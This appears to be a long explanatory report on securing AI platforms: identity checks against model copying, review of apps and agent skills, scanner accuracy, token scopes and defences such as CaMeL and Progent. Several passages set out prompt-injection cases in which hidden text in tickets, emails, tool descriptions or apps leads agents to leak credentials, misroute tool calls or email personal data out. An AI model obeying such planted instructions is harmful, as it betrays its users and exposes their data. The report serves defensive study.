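In 2026 Anthropic reported that other AI developers had used fraudulent accounts in campaigns to copy its models. They sent Claude large numbers of questions and trained their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. Copying at that scale takes many accounts, because an operator can limit how much each account sends and may notice one that sends too much.

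Identity checks could be a real obstacle to abusers. OpenAI lets a person verify only one account or organisation, so each extra verified account requires another person with a genuine document. A well-funded company could still pay people to lend their names, but that adds expense and leaves witnesses. The larger weakness is that OpenAI and Anthropic ask for ID only in certain cases, so a copier who is content with an ordinary model may never have to show any. Anthropic can also ask for ID during what it calls routine integrity checks, which might catch some of the accounts it suspects.

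Checking who a developer is doesn't stop abusers who use stolen API keys, because a key works for anyone who has it. In early 2025, Microsoft disclosed that a network it calls Storm-2139 had used stolen customer keys to get into Microsoft's AI services and had sold the access to others, who made abusive images. Verifying every one of those customers would not have stopped the theft, because the keys belonged to them.

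Operators have to prevent this by protecting the key. The hardware device that OpenAI requires protects a person's sign-in, but it would not stop a thief who copied an API key from a company's server. For GPT-6 Cyber, one of its specialised security models, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from internet addresses it has approved in advance. A thief with the key would then also have to send requests through the customer's network. Restricting addresses is practical for a bank with fixed offices and servers, but much less so for a student who works in cafés.

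A reseller can honestly pass an identity check and then sell access to customers the platform operator doesn't know. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that cyberattacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September, and that some of the attackers were using illicitly resold access to models. The resellers may have shown valid ID and paid every bill. Ordinary downstream developers create the same gap, since the travel agency's assistant also serves people whose names the operator never learns. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's check covers the organisation and not its individual users.

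Checking a developer's users directly is a partial remedy, but it requires the developer's cooperation. Someone who uses Claude through another company's coding tool can ask that company for an enrolment link and then apply to Anthropic directly. This works only on products that support it, and an illicit reseller is unlikely to offer the link. To find such a reseller, the operator has to monitor for an account that behaves like many people.

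### Should the law require bank-style checks?

Banks have a legal duty to know their customers, mainly to prevent money laundering. A bank has to identify the customer, confirm the identity with documents and understand what the account is for. It must then watch for payments that don't match what it knows about the customer, and report suspicious ones to the authorities. OpenAI already does much of the initial checking by choice. It may compare a business with official registers, screen it for risk and ask about its intended use, and individuals who want trusted cyber access go through a "know-your-customer" check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

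The best argument for making these checks a legal duty is that a suspicious customer refused by one company can try a competitor that asks fewer questions, and the careful company loses the sale. A common legal minimum would remove the competitor's advantage. It could also cover resellers by requiring any firm that sells access to a model to identify its own buyers. Banks that hold accounts for other banks face a similar problem, and they must look into how those banks vet their customers.

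The comparison with banks is weaker once something has gone wrong, because a bank can sometimes freeze a suspicious payment, but a model company can't take back an answer. A duty to report would therefore come too late to stop the first harmful answer, though it might prevent many later ones.

Privacy is a serious objection, because the checks create records that link named people to what they asked a model. TechRadar reported that Anthropic's ID checks have worried some users. Anthropic says it collects as little as it can, does not train models on the data, and leaves the images with Persona, the firm that runs the checks. But it also acknowledges that it will disclose the data when a valid legal process requires it, and EFF fears the same kind of disclosure from Google's register. The best protection is not to collect the ID at all. A law could require ID only for dangerous capabilities,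 so that a student who wants help with an essay would not have to provide it.

Any check will exclude some honest people. They may lack an accepted document, live in a country that the company doesn't serve, or use a pseudonym for their own safety. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, so a hospital's security team outside those regions can't get it even if it can prove its identity. Limited access without ID is a good solution for most uses, and Google's 50-device account is one possible model. But it doesn't help the hospital, which needs the restricted capability. The hospital could perhaps buy a security product that uses Mythos, if one is sold in its country.

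Checks would also burden small developers more than large companies, which have staff to gather documents and answer questions. A programmer working alone has to stop work and do it herself. Ten minutes and a photo are not much to ask, and a law could forbid fees for small accounts. The burden would be much heavier if she also had to identify every user of her product. A rule could exempt her from this unless she resells direct access to a restricted model, since a customer who can only use her product to ask about a travel refund poses little risk.

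The hardest objection to answer is that some capable models don't require an account. Developers can download an open-weight model, one whose maker has published its internal parameters, and run it on their own computers. The National Cyber Security Centre found that attackers were using cheap open models as well as resold access, so strict checks on hosted models would push some abusers towards downloads. Checks are still worth having where a hosted model can do something dangerous that no downloadable model can. That is a good reason to check people who want Mythos, but not to demand a passport for an older model that is no better than a free download. As open models improve, the law would have to exempt more hosted models.

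## What does review before listing catch?

In app review, a platform operator examines an app, extension or tool before users can find it in a store or directory. The operator can then see what a developer has made, while an identity check only establishes who the developer is. Facebook largely skipped this review and had developers tick a box. Apple and Google review the apps in their stores, and some companies that list tools for AI agents now review those tools too.

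A full review has five steps. Suppose a developer submits a currency converter for AI agents. She declares what it does and what data it needs. Software scans its files for known malware and risky code. It also checks for suspicious instructions, because agents act on text. The operator then runs the converter on an isolated machine and records which files it opens and which servers it contacts. A human reviewer compares all this with the declared purpose, and if nothing looks wrong, the operator lists the converter.

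A product's declared purpose matters throughout review because behaviour that is normal in one product can be alarming in another. A password manager has to read saved passwords, for example, but a currency converter has no reason to.

### What Apple and Google report

Apple reviewed more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million, or about 22%, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). It also closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns and rejected 138,000 developer enrolments. That year, Google kept 1.75 million apps off Google Play for breaking its policies and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. Google runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes.

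Most of these rejections may have had little to do with attacks. Apple attributes 443,000 to privacy violations, 371,000 to spam, copying or misleading users, and 22,000 to hidden features. Together these groups make up at most about two fifths of the total, since some submissions may fall into more than one. Apple counts submissions, so a developer who fails twice and then passes adds two rejections.

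More importantly, neither company reports how many harmful apps it approved, so nobody can calculate what share the reviewers caught. One hint is Apple's report that in 2025 it removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities and were then changed to commit fraud.

Google banned 333,000 developer accounts in 2023, 158,000 in 2024 and 80,000 in 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*. The number of apps it blocked fell from 2.36 million in 2024 to 1.75 million in 2025. Google says its protections are deterring bad actors from trying, as reported in Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*. That may be true, but the counts would also fall if attackers had become better at passing review, and Google could have attributed a rise to better detection.

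### Malicious Chrome extensions

The evidence is better for the Chrome Web Store, which offers extensions, small programs that add features to Google's browser. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) describes a detection system that Google used on the store and puts its detection rate at 96.5%. Over three years Google found 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all extensions submitted, and removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation. Fewer than 100 escaped immediate detection, but they infected more than 50 million users. An operator can therefore catch almost every malicious extension and still leave many users exposed if one it misses becomes popular.

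Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) give a much worse picture in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, a study of 10,426 extensions that Google removed for containing malware between July 2020 and May 2023. On average, 380 days passed between an extension's last update and its removal. One stayed in the store for eight and a half years. Together, the malicious extensions had 280 million users, or 346 million including extensions that broke other policies or had known security holes. These totals count a person once for each such extension they had.

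The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they covered different sets of extensions. Jagpal and colleagues counted everything submitted, while Hsu and colleagues mostly saw what had survived the first day. Hsu and colleagues got their data from a service that copied the store's listings once a day, so it would usually have missed an extension that Google removed within 25 minutes. Their figures also leave out any malware that Google never found.

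User ratings did not help identify the malicious extensions. Among extensions with ratings, the malicious ones had a median score of almost exactly 5 out of 5. Google also seems to have missed some extensions that should have been easy to catch. Nine screenshot extensions shared identical background code, and Google removed three of them for policy violations on three different dates in early 2023. Hsu and colleagues concluded that reviewers were not comparing new suspects with extensions they had already removed. Google had removed 1,041 of one developer's extensions as malware, but the developer still had 434 in the store.

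### OpenAI's early review of API products

When OpenAI launched its API in 2020 as a private beta, developers needed its approval before they could open a product to the public. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list and said safety progress had made wider access possible, citing models that followed instructions better and a free content filter for developers. A year later it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring.

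Reviewing each of the 4 million developers for half an hour would have taken a thousand people about a year. But Apple handles 9.1 million submissions a year, so volume alone doesn't explain why review suits an app store better than a model API. An iPhone app also arrives as a package that Apple can take apart and run. A product built on a model API stays on the developer's own server, and its software writes many of its prompts while it runs. The reviewer therefore sees a demonstration and a description, and a developer planning fraud would make sure the demonstration looked legitimate.

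### ChatGPT plugins and the GPT Store

Review returned when OpenAI began listing third-party developers' products inside ChatGPT, starting in 2023 with plugins, the forerunners of today's apps. Iqbal and colleagues evaluated the plugins and raised privacy and safety concerns. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) traces those concerns to the fact that third parties wrote the plugins and ChatGPT relied on natural-language descriptions of what each plugin did.

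Later in 2023 OpenAI let anyone build a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions and, optionally, a link to an outside service. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 755,297 custom GPTs that found 2,051 that broke OpenAI's policies, or one in 368.

Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, looked more closely at 10,000 GPTs. They got almost all of them to reveal their instructions, which let them compare each GPT's purpose with the data it sent to outside services. Of the 1,568 that used such a service, 738 collected users' queries, which some services, such as search, need in order to work. Only 8 collected personal information, such as email addresses, that their function did not require. OpenAI had a review process for GPTs but warned that it "does not independently verify the API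 provider's privacy and security practices".

### What AI directories check now

OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT apps are more demanding. When OpenAI opened submissions in December 2025, it required a verified developer, a privacy policy, tool descriptions that match what the tools do, and labels on any tool that can change or delete something. An app may request only the data it needs. Reviewers can check these requirements before listing an app, but not what happens to the data afterwards.

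Anthropic reviews connectors for its directory against a similar policy, which also bans hidden instructions in tool descriptions. However, it warns in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that it does not audit the security of MCP servers. A directory listing means that a connector met the directory's rules, a lower standard than a security audit.

The official MCP registry does much less. It confirms that a publisher controls the name a server is listed under, so a stranger can't list a server as if it came from a well-known company. It leaves scanning for malicious code to the sites that host the software and to directories that draw on the registry.

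Skill stores vary the most. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared five. Three, ClawHub, SkillMD and skills.sh, run several scanners each. The other two, SkillsMP and skills.rest, run none, although SkillsMP indexes more than four million skill files. A user who finds a skill on either of these two sites could easily assume that somebody has checked it.

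### ClawHub before and after its first attack

ClawHub is the public skill store for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In early February 2026, publishers needed only a file of instructions and a week-old GitHub account to publish a skill, according to the security company Snyk (2026). ClawHub did no security review. Publishers were adding over 500 skills a day by then, up from fewer than 50 a day in mid-January.

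Another security company, Koi Research, audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones in a campaign it named ClawHavoc. It later raised the count to 824 as the store grew. The malicious skills looked like ordinary utilities, but their setup instructions led users or their agents to install software that stole passwords or gave an attacker control of the machine.

By the end of May, ClawHub had built a review process, which Koc and colleagues describe. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. Each skill goes through three:

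- **Fixed rules** search the files for risky patterns, such as code that reads credentials.
- **VirusTotal** runs the files through about 70 antivirus engines.
- **SkillSpector**, NVIDIA's scanner, uses a language model to judge whether the instructions give an agent too much power or conceal something.

A second language model, usually GPT-5.5, reads the three reports and information about the skill's origin, then gives a verdict. It classified 61.9% of 67,453 skills as clean, 37.8% as suspicious and 0.3% as malicious. ClawHub does not routinely run skills to see what they do.

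The scanners rarely agreed. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 82% were flagged by only one and just 468 by all three. Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they examine different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills with a malicious verdict, and SkillSpector flagged 7%. Among skills with a suspicious verdict, VirusTotal flagged 13% and SkillSpector 75%. The model reached about a quarter of its malicious verdicts without an alert from any scanner, relying instead on the skill's origin and moderation history.

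These figures measure agreement among the tools, not accuracy, because the verdict also comes from a model. The same scanner can get very different results in another test. When Yang and colleagues ran SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 and gave it every file, it caught 94% of malicious skills. In ClawHub's process it mainly received instructions and declared capabilities, which probably explains much of the gap.

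Some of the difficult cases would also be hard for a human reviewer. A well-known OpenClaw maintainer published a genuine remote control for Roku television devices. It also accepted commands through the messaging service Telegram, with no clear limit on who could send them, and the description didn't make this plain. ClawHub marked it suspicious. A skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer received SkillSpector's highest risk score but still got a clean verdict, because its description openly stated what it did.

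### Why the audits disagree

Estimates of how many skills are malicious differ by a factor of more than 70. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) gives another count, from Snyk, covering ClawHub and a small sample of skills.sh.

| Audit | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Research | ClawHub, early 2026 | Malicious skills | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) |
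| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Mostly ClawHub, February 2026 | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) |
| The same audit | The same skills | Skills with a critical security issue | 534 of 3,984 (13.4%) |
| The same audit | The same skills | Skills with any security flaw | 1,467 of 3,984 (36.8%) |
| Liu and colleagues | SkillsMP and skills.rest, January 2026 | Skills seen to behave maliciously | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |
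| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub, 31 May 2026 | Malicious verdicts from ClawHub's own review | 206 of 67,453 (0.3%) |

Part of the difference comes from where and when the researchers looked. Koi Research examined one store during an attack. Liu and colleagues collected the skills they studied in January, before that attack became known, from two sites that index public code and did not cover ClawHub.

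The audits also used different standards of proof. Liu and colleagues first flagged 4,287 skills that contained suspicious patterns. They ran each one on an isolated machine with fake passwords as bait, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers then examined those by hand and confirmed that 157 were malicious. Liu and colleagues describe this as a lower bound, partly because each run had a 60-second limit. They also rechecked 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed skills and found that 1.9% were malicious. If that rate held for all 4,130, there were about 78 more malicious skills, which would raise the total by about half.

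But the 157 may also be too high. Yang and colleagues reviewed the same skills and judged only 95 to be malicious, 34 benign, and the rest risky or unclear. The sites removed all 157 after receiving Liu and colleagues' report. Liu and colleagues treat this as independent confirmation, but it is fairly weak, because a site loses almost nothing by removing a skill that security researchers have complained about.

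Copies can also inflate the count of malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, mostly from a few large campaigns. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates, which left 193, and confirmed 148 of them as malicious. Counting every copy is reasonable for measuring a user's chance of encountering a malicious skill, but it overstates how many different attacks a scanner has to recognise.

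The largest percentages reflect careless skills more than malicious ones. Snyk's 36.8% includes skills that handle passwords badly or fetch text from websites an attacker could alter. Snyk called all 1,467 skills in that figure "malicious payloads" in the headline of its announcement, but reported 76 malicious payloads in the text. A flawed skill can still lead to harm, and *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues for measuring malicious intent and exposure to harm separately. It cites a study of 473 popular skills in which most had some configuration that carried out a malicious action. A store should remove a malicious skill and ban its publisher, but the author of a careless one mostly needs to be told what to fix.

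### Why most alerts are false alarms

Attackers have repeatedly evaded automated scanners. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in ClawHub and two other stores that already had security checks. False alarms are also a problem, though a less obvious one, because malicious skills are so rare.

Suppose a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Among the 98,380 skills, it would catch about 149 of the 157 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 1,964 of the 98,223 harmless ones. Only 7% of its roughly 2,113 alerts would be correct.

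Real scanners do worse. Yang and colleagues tested six of them on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, and the table applies three of their results to the same store.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Found, of 157 | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 2% | 149 | 1,964 | 7% |
| skill-vetter (with the model Qwen3.6) | 93.0% | 6.3% | 146 | 6,188 | 2% |
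| Cisco's skill-scanner (with Qwen3.6) | 95.1% | 17.8% | 149 | 17,484 | 1% |
| ClawHub's fixed rules | 7.4% | 0% | 12 | 0 | 100% |

In the test, 96% of skill-vetter's alerts were correct because well over half of the skills were malicious. The calculation assumes that the harmless skills in a store resemble those in the test. Some of the test's harmless skills were unusually hard to judge, so the real false alarm rate could be lower. ClawHub's fixed rules raised no false alarms on 591 harmless skills, but that result is compatible with several hundred false alarms among 98,000.

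An alert is much more likely to be right when attacks are common. In a store like the one Koi Research examined, where 12% of skills were malicious, the hypothetical scanner would find 324 of the 341 and wrongly flag about 50, so 87% of its alerts would be right. A store could reasonably block every flagged skill during such an attack, but doing so when attacks are rare would mostly punish honest developers.

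Yang and colleagues also found that false alarms most often arose when a skill needed access to passwords, keys or local files to do its job. One scanner blocked a telephone-booking skill for sending a secret key to the service that had issued it. In many of the misses, a language-model scanner described the malicious behaviour correctly in its notes but then classed it as harmless or rated its severity too low to block the skill. When the researchers rewrote skill-vetter's prompt, its overall accuracy improved in eight of nine tests.

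Scanning costs very little. At the prices Yang and colleagues calculated, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 could check 85,000 skills for about $100. Human review costs more, because one person spending ten minutes on each of the invented scanner's 2,113 alerts would need about nine working weeks. A large store could afford that, and the review would spare nearly two thousand honest developers a wrongful rejection.

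A trial run can shorten the review queue. In a study by Liu and colleagues, it reduced 4,287 suspect skills to 762. A more selective scanner also helps. MalSkills flagged only 620 of about 150,000 skills, and reviewers confirmed that 400 of them (65%) were malicious. The number of malicious skills it missed is unknown.

When a reviewer confirms that a skill is malicious, the store could save more effort by searching for copies and holding everything else from that publisher. Liu and colleagues traced 54% of the malicious skills in their study to a single actor, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found one ClawHub publisher with more than 40 malicious skills that followed the same pattern. The obvious response for a publisher caught this way is to open another account, which meant waiting a week under ClawHub's rules in February 2026.

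## How far can permissions confine a third-party tool?

A malicious tool that gets past review can still do only what its permissions allow. The guiding rule is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its job.

Phones enforce this in two ways. The operating system limits what each app may request, such as the camera or the contact list, and it keeps the apps apart. Android runs each app as a separate user, and the system checks an app's permission before letting it access another app's data, as Wang and colleagues describe. Apple confines each iPhone app in a similar way. A torch app without permission to read contacts therefore can't get them from the phone or from a messaging app's memory.

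Limits on requests would do little without separation between apps, because any app could take what the others had. AI agents mostly lack this separation, even though they have limits on requests.

### Text messages and call logs on Android

Google had always required developers to request only the permissions their apps needed, according to Bankhead (2018), a product director at Google Play. In October 2018 it stopped letting developers decide whether their apps needed call logs and text messages, and allowed only the app a user had chosen as the default for calls or texts to read them. Text messages are valuable to criminals because many banks use them to send login codes.

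Google also offered narrower substitutes. An app that confirmed a user's phone number by texting her a code could now do so without access to all her messages. Developers had 90 days to adapt. Those with a good reason to keep the access had to declare it on a form, and in January 2019 Google warned that it would remove apps whose developers had not submitted one (Bankhead, 2019, *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*).

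*How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019* (Ahn, 2020) reports that the number of apps with access to messages or call logs fell by 98%. The remaining 2% needed this data for their main function, while the others either managed without it or left the store. The figure is Google's own, and it measures access rather than abuse. But an app that can't read messages can't leak them, so the number of apps with access is a fair guide to the risk here.

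Some honest developers lost features when Google restricted the call log and SMS permissions. The anti-theft app Cerberus had let owners text commands to a lost phone that had no internet connection, and a call recorder had used the call log to match recordings to phone numbers, according to XDA Developers' *Google will remove unapproved apps that use call log/SMS permissions*. The developer of Tasker, an automation app, appealed, and Google exempted automation apps. Google still restricts these permissions and requires developers to submit a declaration if they want an exception.

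Removing the permission worked better than asking developers to request less access, and it spared users a decision that many would have made badly. The operator of a connector directory could do the same by refusing full mailbox access to any connector whose developer can't show a need for it. The operator would also have to offer narrower scopes, or honest developers would have nothing to switch to.

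### Scopes and tokens for agents

When an agent connects to an outside server, the access token sets the first limits. Under the current rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which took effect in July, the agent's software should request only the scopes it needs. The server usually specifies which scopes a request requires. If it doesn't, the software requests every scope the server publishes.

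The developer of a tool writes the list of scopes meant to limit it. The protocol's designers intend the published list to be a minimum, but the protocol does not check this. Only the user or the service that issues the token can refuse a request, and a server can ask for wider scopes later.

The rules also don't cover every server. Authorization is optional in MCP, and servers that run on the user's own machine instead take their credentials from settings on that machine.

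Where the rules do apply, every token has an audience, meaning the one server that may accept it. Suppose a hostile flight-booking server receives a user's token and presents it to the user's calendar server. The calendar server must reject it because the token's audience is the flight-booking server. Servers also must not pass on tokens they receive. A thief could still use a stolen token at the server it was meant for.

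The July revision tightened the rules for how an agent's software deals with the services that issue tokens. A hostile issuer could otherwise trick the software into handing over a login code from an honest issuer. The software must now record which issuer it expects and compare that with the name in the reply. However, issuers "should" include their name but are not required to, and if an issuer neither includes it nor advertises that it does, the software proceeds without the check. According to the release announcement from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, software may also no longer reuse one issuer's credentials with another, and the project is phasing out a way for software to register itself with an issuer on the spot.

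Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such refinements and notes that none is a new idea in authorization. They make it clearer who holds which token but don't address why a model decides to make a call.

### Read-only tools, administrators and sandboxes

A platform operator can also restrict what kinds of tools an agent gets. In 2025, OpenAI accepted custom connectors for ChatGPT's deep research mode only if they had exactly two tools, one to search and one to fetch documents. Neither could change or delete anything.

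The limit did not stop data from getting out. For Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a security researcher built a connector with just those two tools and used it alongside Linear, a service that tracks software tasks. Hidden instructions led ChatGPT to gather a service's details and login credentials from several Linear tickets and put them into one search query to his server. A search query sends text to whoever runs the search tool, so a tool that only reads can still carry data out. The research ran for ten minutes or more without asking the user anything, although the queries were visible in a side panel. The test is over a year old and OpenAI may have changed the product since, but any search tool that a stranger runs could carry data out in the same way.

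A company's administrator can set limits for all employees. Anthropic lets administrators authorise a connector once and assign it through the company's existing login system, so that, for example, only the finance team's agents have the accounting connector. The connector already works when employees first log in, which is convenient but means that they may never have chosen it.

Since July, MCP requests have also carried the tool's name outside the request body, so a company's network can block a tool without reading the body. Blocking by name can stop an agent from sending any email, but it can't restrict the agent to emailing colleagues.

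Many organisations instead write such limits as instructions to the model. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) treats this as a common mistake. In Claude Code, an instruction in a project file is only advice to the model, while permission rules and sandboxes are enforced. Users can still switch off these enforced limits unless they are set in a policy managed by the organisation.

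A sandbox is a closed environment where software can reach only certain files and network addresses. It suits local MCP servers and the scripts in skills. The password-stealing programs that spread through ClawHub would have found few passwords in a well-built sandbox. But a sandbox on the user's machine can't confine a remote server, which runs on the developer's computers. Sandboxes also restrict what code can do, but not what the text passed to a model can say. ChatGPT runs the visible part of each app in a sandbox inside the browser, and Wang and colleagues' app carried out its attack from within that sandbox, using an official function for sending messages to the model.

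### A mail assistant with three levels of access

Suppose a user has an assistant that handles her email, and a stranger sends her a message containing hidden instructions for the assistant. The access levels below are simplified, and real mail services each divide access differently.

| Access | What the assistant can do | What the hostile message could achieve | Remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
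| Read-only | Read and summarise mail | A false summary, perhaps one that leaves out the bank's fraud warning | The user has to believe it |
| Draft-only | Also write drafts | A reply to a supplier with the wrong account number or an extra recipient | The user has to press send |
| Full send | Also send mail in her name | Her inbox forwarded to the stranger, or a scam sent to all her contacts | None, unless the assistant asks first |

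Each broader level of permission removes an obstacle for an attacker. Draft-only access is a good compromise for most users because the assistant still writes the messages and they can check each one before sending it. It protects them less if they send twenty drafts a day without rereading them.

The table applies only to an assistant with no other tools. If it can also search the web or use another connector, even the read-only version could leak mail, by the route that Embrace The Red demonstrated. Access to a mailbox can also open other accounts, because many services send password-reset links by email, and an assistant with a browser could follow one. An operator has to judge the agent's tools together, because two connectors that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination, and the developer of each may know nothing about the other.

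Scopes also restrict purpose and time only coarsely. An assistant that needs to send one reply on Monday gets permission to send anything to anyone, and still has that permission on Tuesday.

### The confused deputy

When the assistant forwards the inbox to the stranger, the request passes every check described so far. The token is genuine, it names the right server, and its scope covers sending mail, so the mail service treats the request as authorised.

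This is a confused deputy problem, in which someone induces a trusted program to use its authority on his behalf. Norm Hardy described it in 1988. The stranger has no access to the mailbox, but he only needs to influence the assistant, which does. Permission checks establish what the assistant may do, but not whose wishes it is carrying out.

Older confused deputies were programs with fixed code, and an attacker usually had to find a flaw in how they handled a request. An attacker can misdirect a model with prompt injection alone. The stranger put the injection in an email, and a hostile tool supplier can put it in the tool's description or results, which the model routinely reads.

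### One conversation shared by every app

The first section described how Wang and colleagues' own app misdirected a hotel search in ChatGPT. The app could not call the hotel app's tools, but it could write into the conversation, and that text influenced how the model called them. A user would probably have blamed the hotel app or the model.

The researchers also tried a more aggressive version, using planted text with an instruction to call the hotel app immediately, even though the user hadn't asked for a hotel. This worked on the same six models, although one needed different wording. The researchers do not report how often each attempt succeeded. They wrote the apps they tested and never submitted them to OpenAI's review, so the results show what a connected app can do but do not establish how easily a malicious one could get listed.

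They also found undocumented options that could give an app's message the same priority as OpenAI's own instructions and hide the message from the user. The attack worked without these options, and none of the listed apps whose code they could analyse used them.

The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI decided that the report did not qualify for payment under its security bounty programme, because the programme treated prompt injection as model behaviour and not as a flaw in the platform. That decision does not mean OpenAI found the attack harmless. The undocumented options still worked in May, although no listed app appears to need them and removing them would have been an easy improvement.

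Wang and colleagues call the cause architectural, meaning that no single repair would remove it. OpenAI could withdraw the function the attack used, but 75 of the listed apps relied on it, for example to have the model summarise a result. Other routes would also remain, because an app has to return results and the model has to read each tool's description to determine when to use the tool. Text planted in a description also influenced the model. The newest model they tested resisted instructions in one kind of tool result, so training helps, but unevenly.

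When one Android app sends another a message, the operating system checks who sent it and whether the sender has permission, then delivers it without acting on the contents. ChatGPT's model, by contrast, has to read an app's text to use it, and that text can change what the model does next. The shared conversation also doesn't reliably mark which words came from the user and which from an app.

The problem extends beyond ChatGPT. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), a study of several agents, found no deliberate separation between tools in any of them.

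The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) traces prompt injection, tool misuse and corrupted memory to the same lack of separation.

### Giving each app its own context

The most direct remedy is to divide the conversation so that each app works in its own context, as Wang and colleagues propose. ChatGPT would give each app a summary of what it needs, such as a city and two dates, and check the app's reply. Text planted by a sightseeing app could then not reach the hotel app directly.

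But the results still have to return to the main conversation in ordinary language. If a hotel app reports that the user prefers a certain city, that may be a helpful detail or a planted instruction. Only a model can distinguish the two, and that model can be manipulated in the same way. Wang and colleagues conclude that division would reduce the risk but can't remove it. They have not built the design, so nobody knows how much it would reduce attacks or usefulness.

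They also suggest quicker measures. ChatGPT could show every message that an app writes into the conversation, labeled with the app's name. It could also ask the user before content from one app leads to a call to another, though this would interrupt the user more often.

Provenance labels record where each piece of text came from. They act as a control only when ordinary software checks them and blocks forbidden actions, whatever the model has decided. A label that only the model reads is advice, which the model may fail to follow.

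### Enforcing rules outside the model

CaMeL, a design for agents, works in this way. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise all job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. A planning model receives only that request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that fetches the records, has them summarised and sends the result to Julie. A second model reads the records and writes the summary, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. An instruction hidden in an applicant's record can spoil the summary but can't add a step to the program.

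*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness that appears when several agents work together. The researchers gave this task to three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinating agent put the summary inside its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole text as a request from its user, obeyed the hidden instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent followed its own rules, but the label marking the text as untrusted was lost in the handover. The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels attached. The weakness matters for third-party tools because a tool may itself be an agent.

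*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent as it is and checks each tool call against a list of rules. The rules cover a call's inputs as well as the tool's name, so a rule can allow Slack messages to Alice only. A model writes the rules from the user's request and revises them as the work goes on. A separate program, which uses logic rather than a language model, determines whether each revision narrows or widens what the agent may do. Narrower rules take effect at once, while wider ones need approval. A hostile email might fool the model into proposing a rule that lets the agent forward the inbox, but that rule would widen the agent's permissions, so someone could refuse it.

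The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded in each test.

| Defence | Test | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo: banking, Slack, travel and office tasks | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent | ASB: ten kinds of agent | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | AgentDojo tasks split among several agents | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | The same | 12.9% | 0.0% |

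The Progent and CaMeL rows are not directly comparable because the researchers used different models. Progent's results come from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Peters-Gill and colleagues averaged results across five models, and nearly all the successful attacks were against the two weakest. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading much into that result, because they used a fixed set of attacks, and in a large public competition attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model.

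### What the defences cost

CaMeL makes agents less useful. On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. If the trend holds, the protection will reduce task completion less as models improve.

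Most of the failures happened because the planning model has to commit to a program before it sees any data. People often learn what to do next from what they have just read, but an agent under CaMeL can do so only if its plan already allowed for it. Shi and colleagues' main example is a user who asks her agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. This task requires the agent to take instructions from the email, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

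Progent can handle Alice's list, because the agent may request wider permissions after reading it. In Shi and colleagues' tests, an agent using Progent completed about as many ordinary tasks as an undefended one. Someone has to judge the requests, but only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every widening, no attack succeeded. The figures in the table come from a harsher test in which the system approved every widening automatically, as a careless user might. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and the researchers doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

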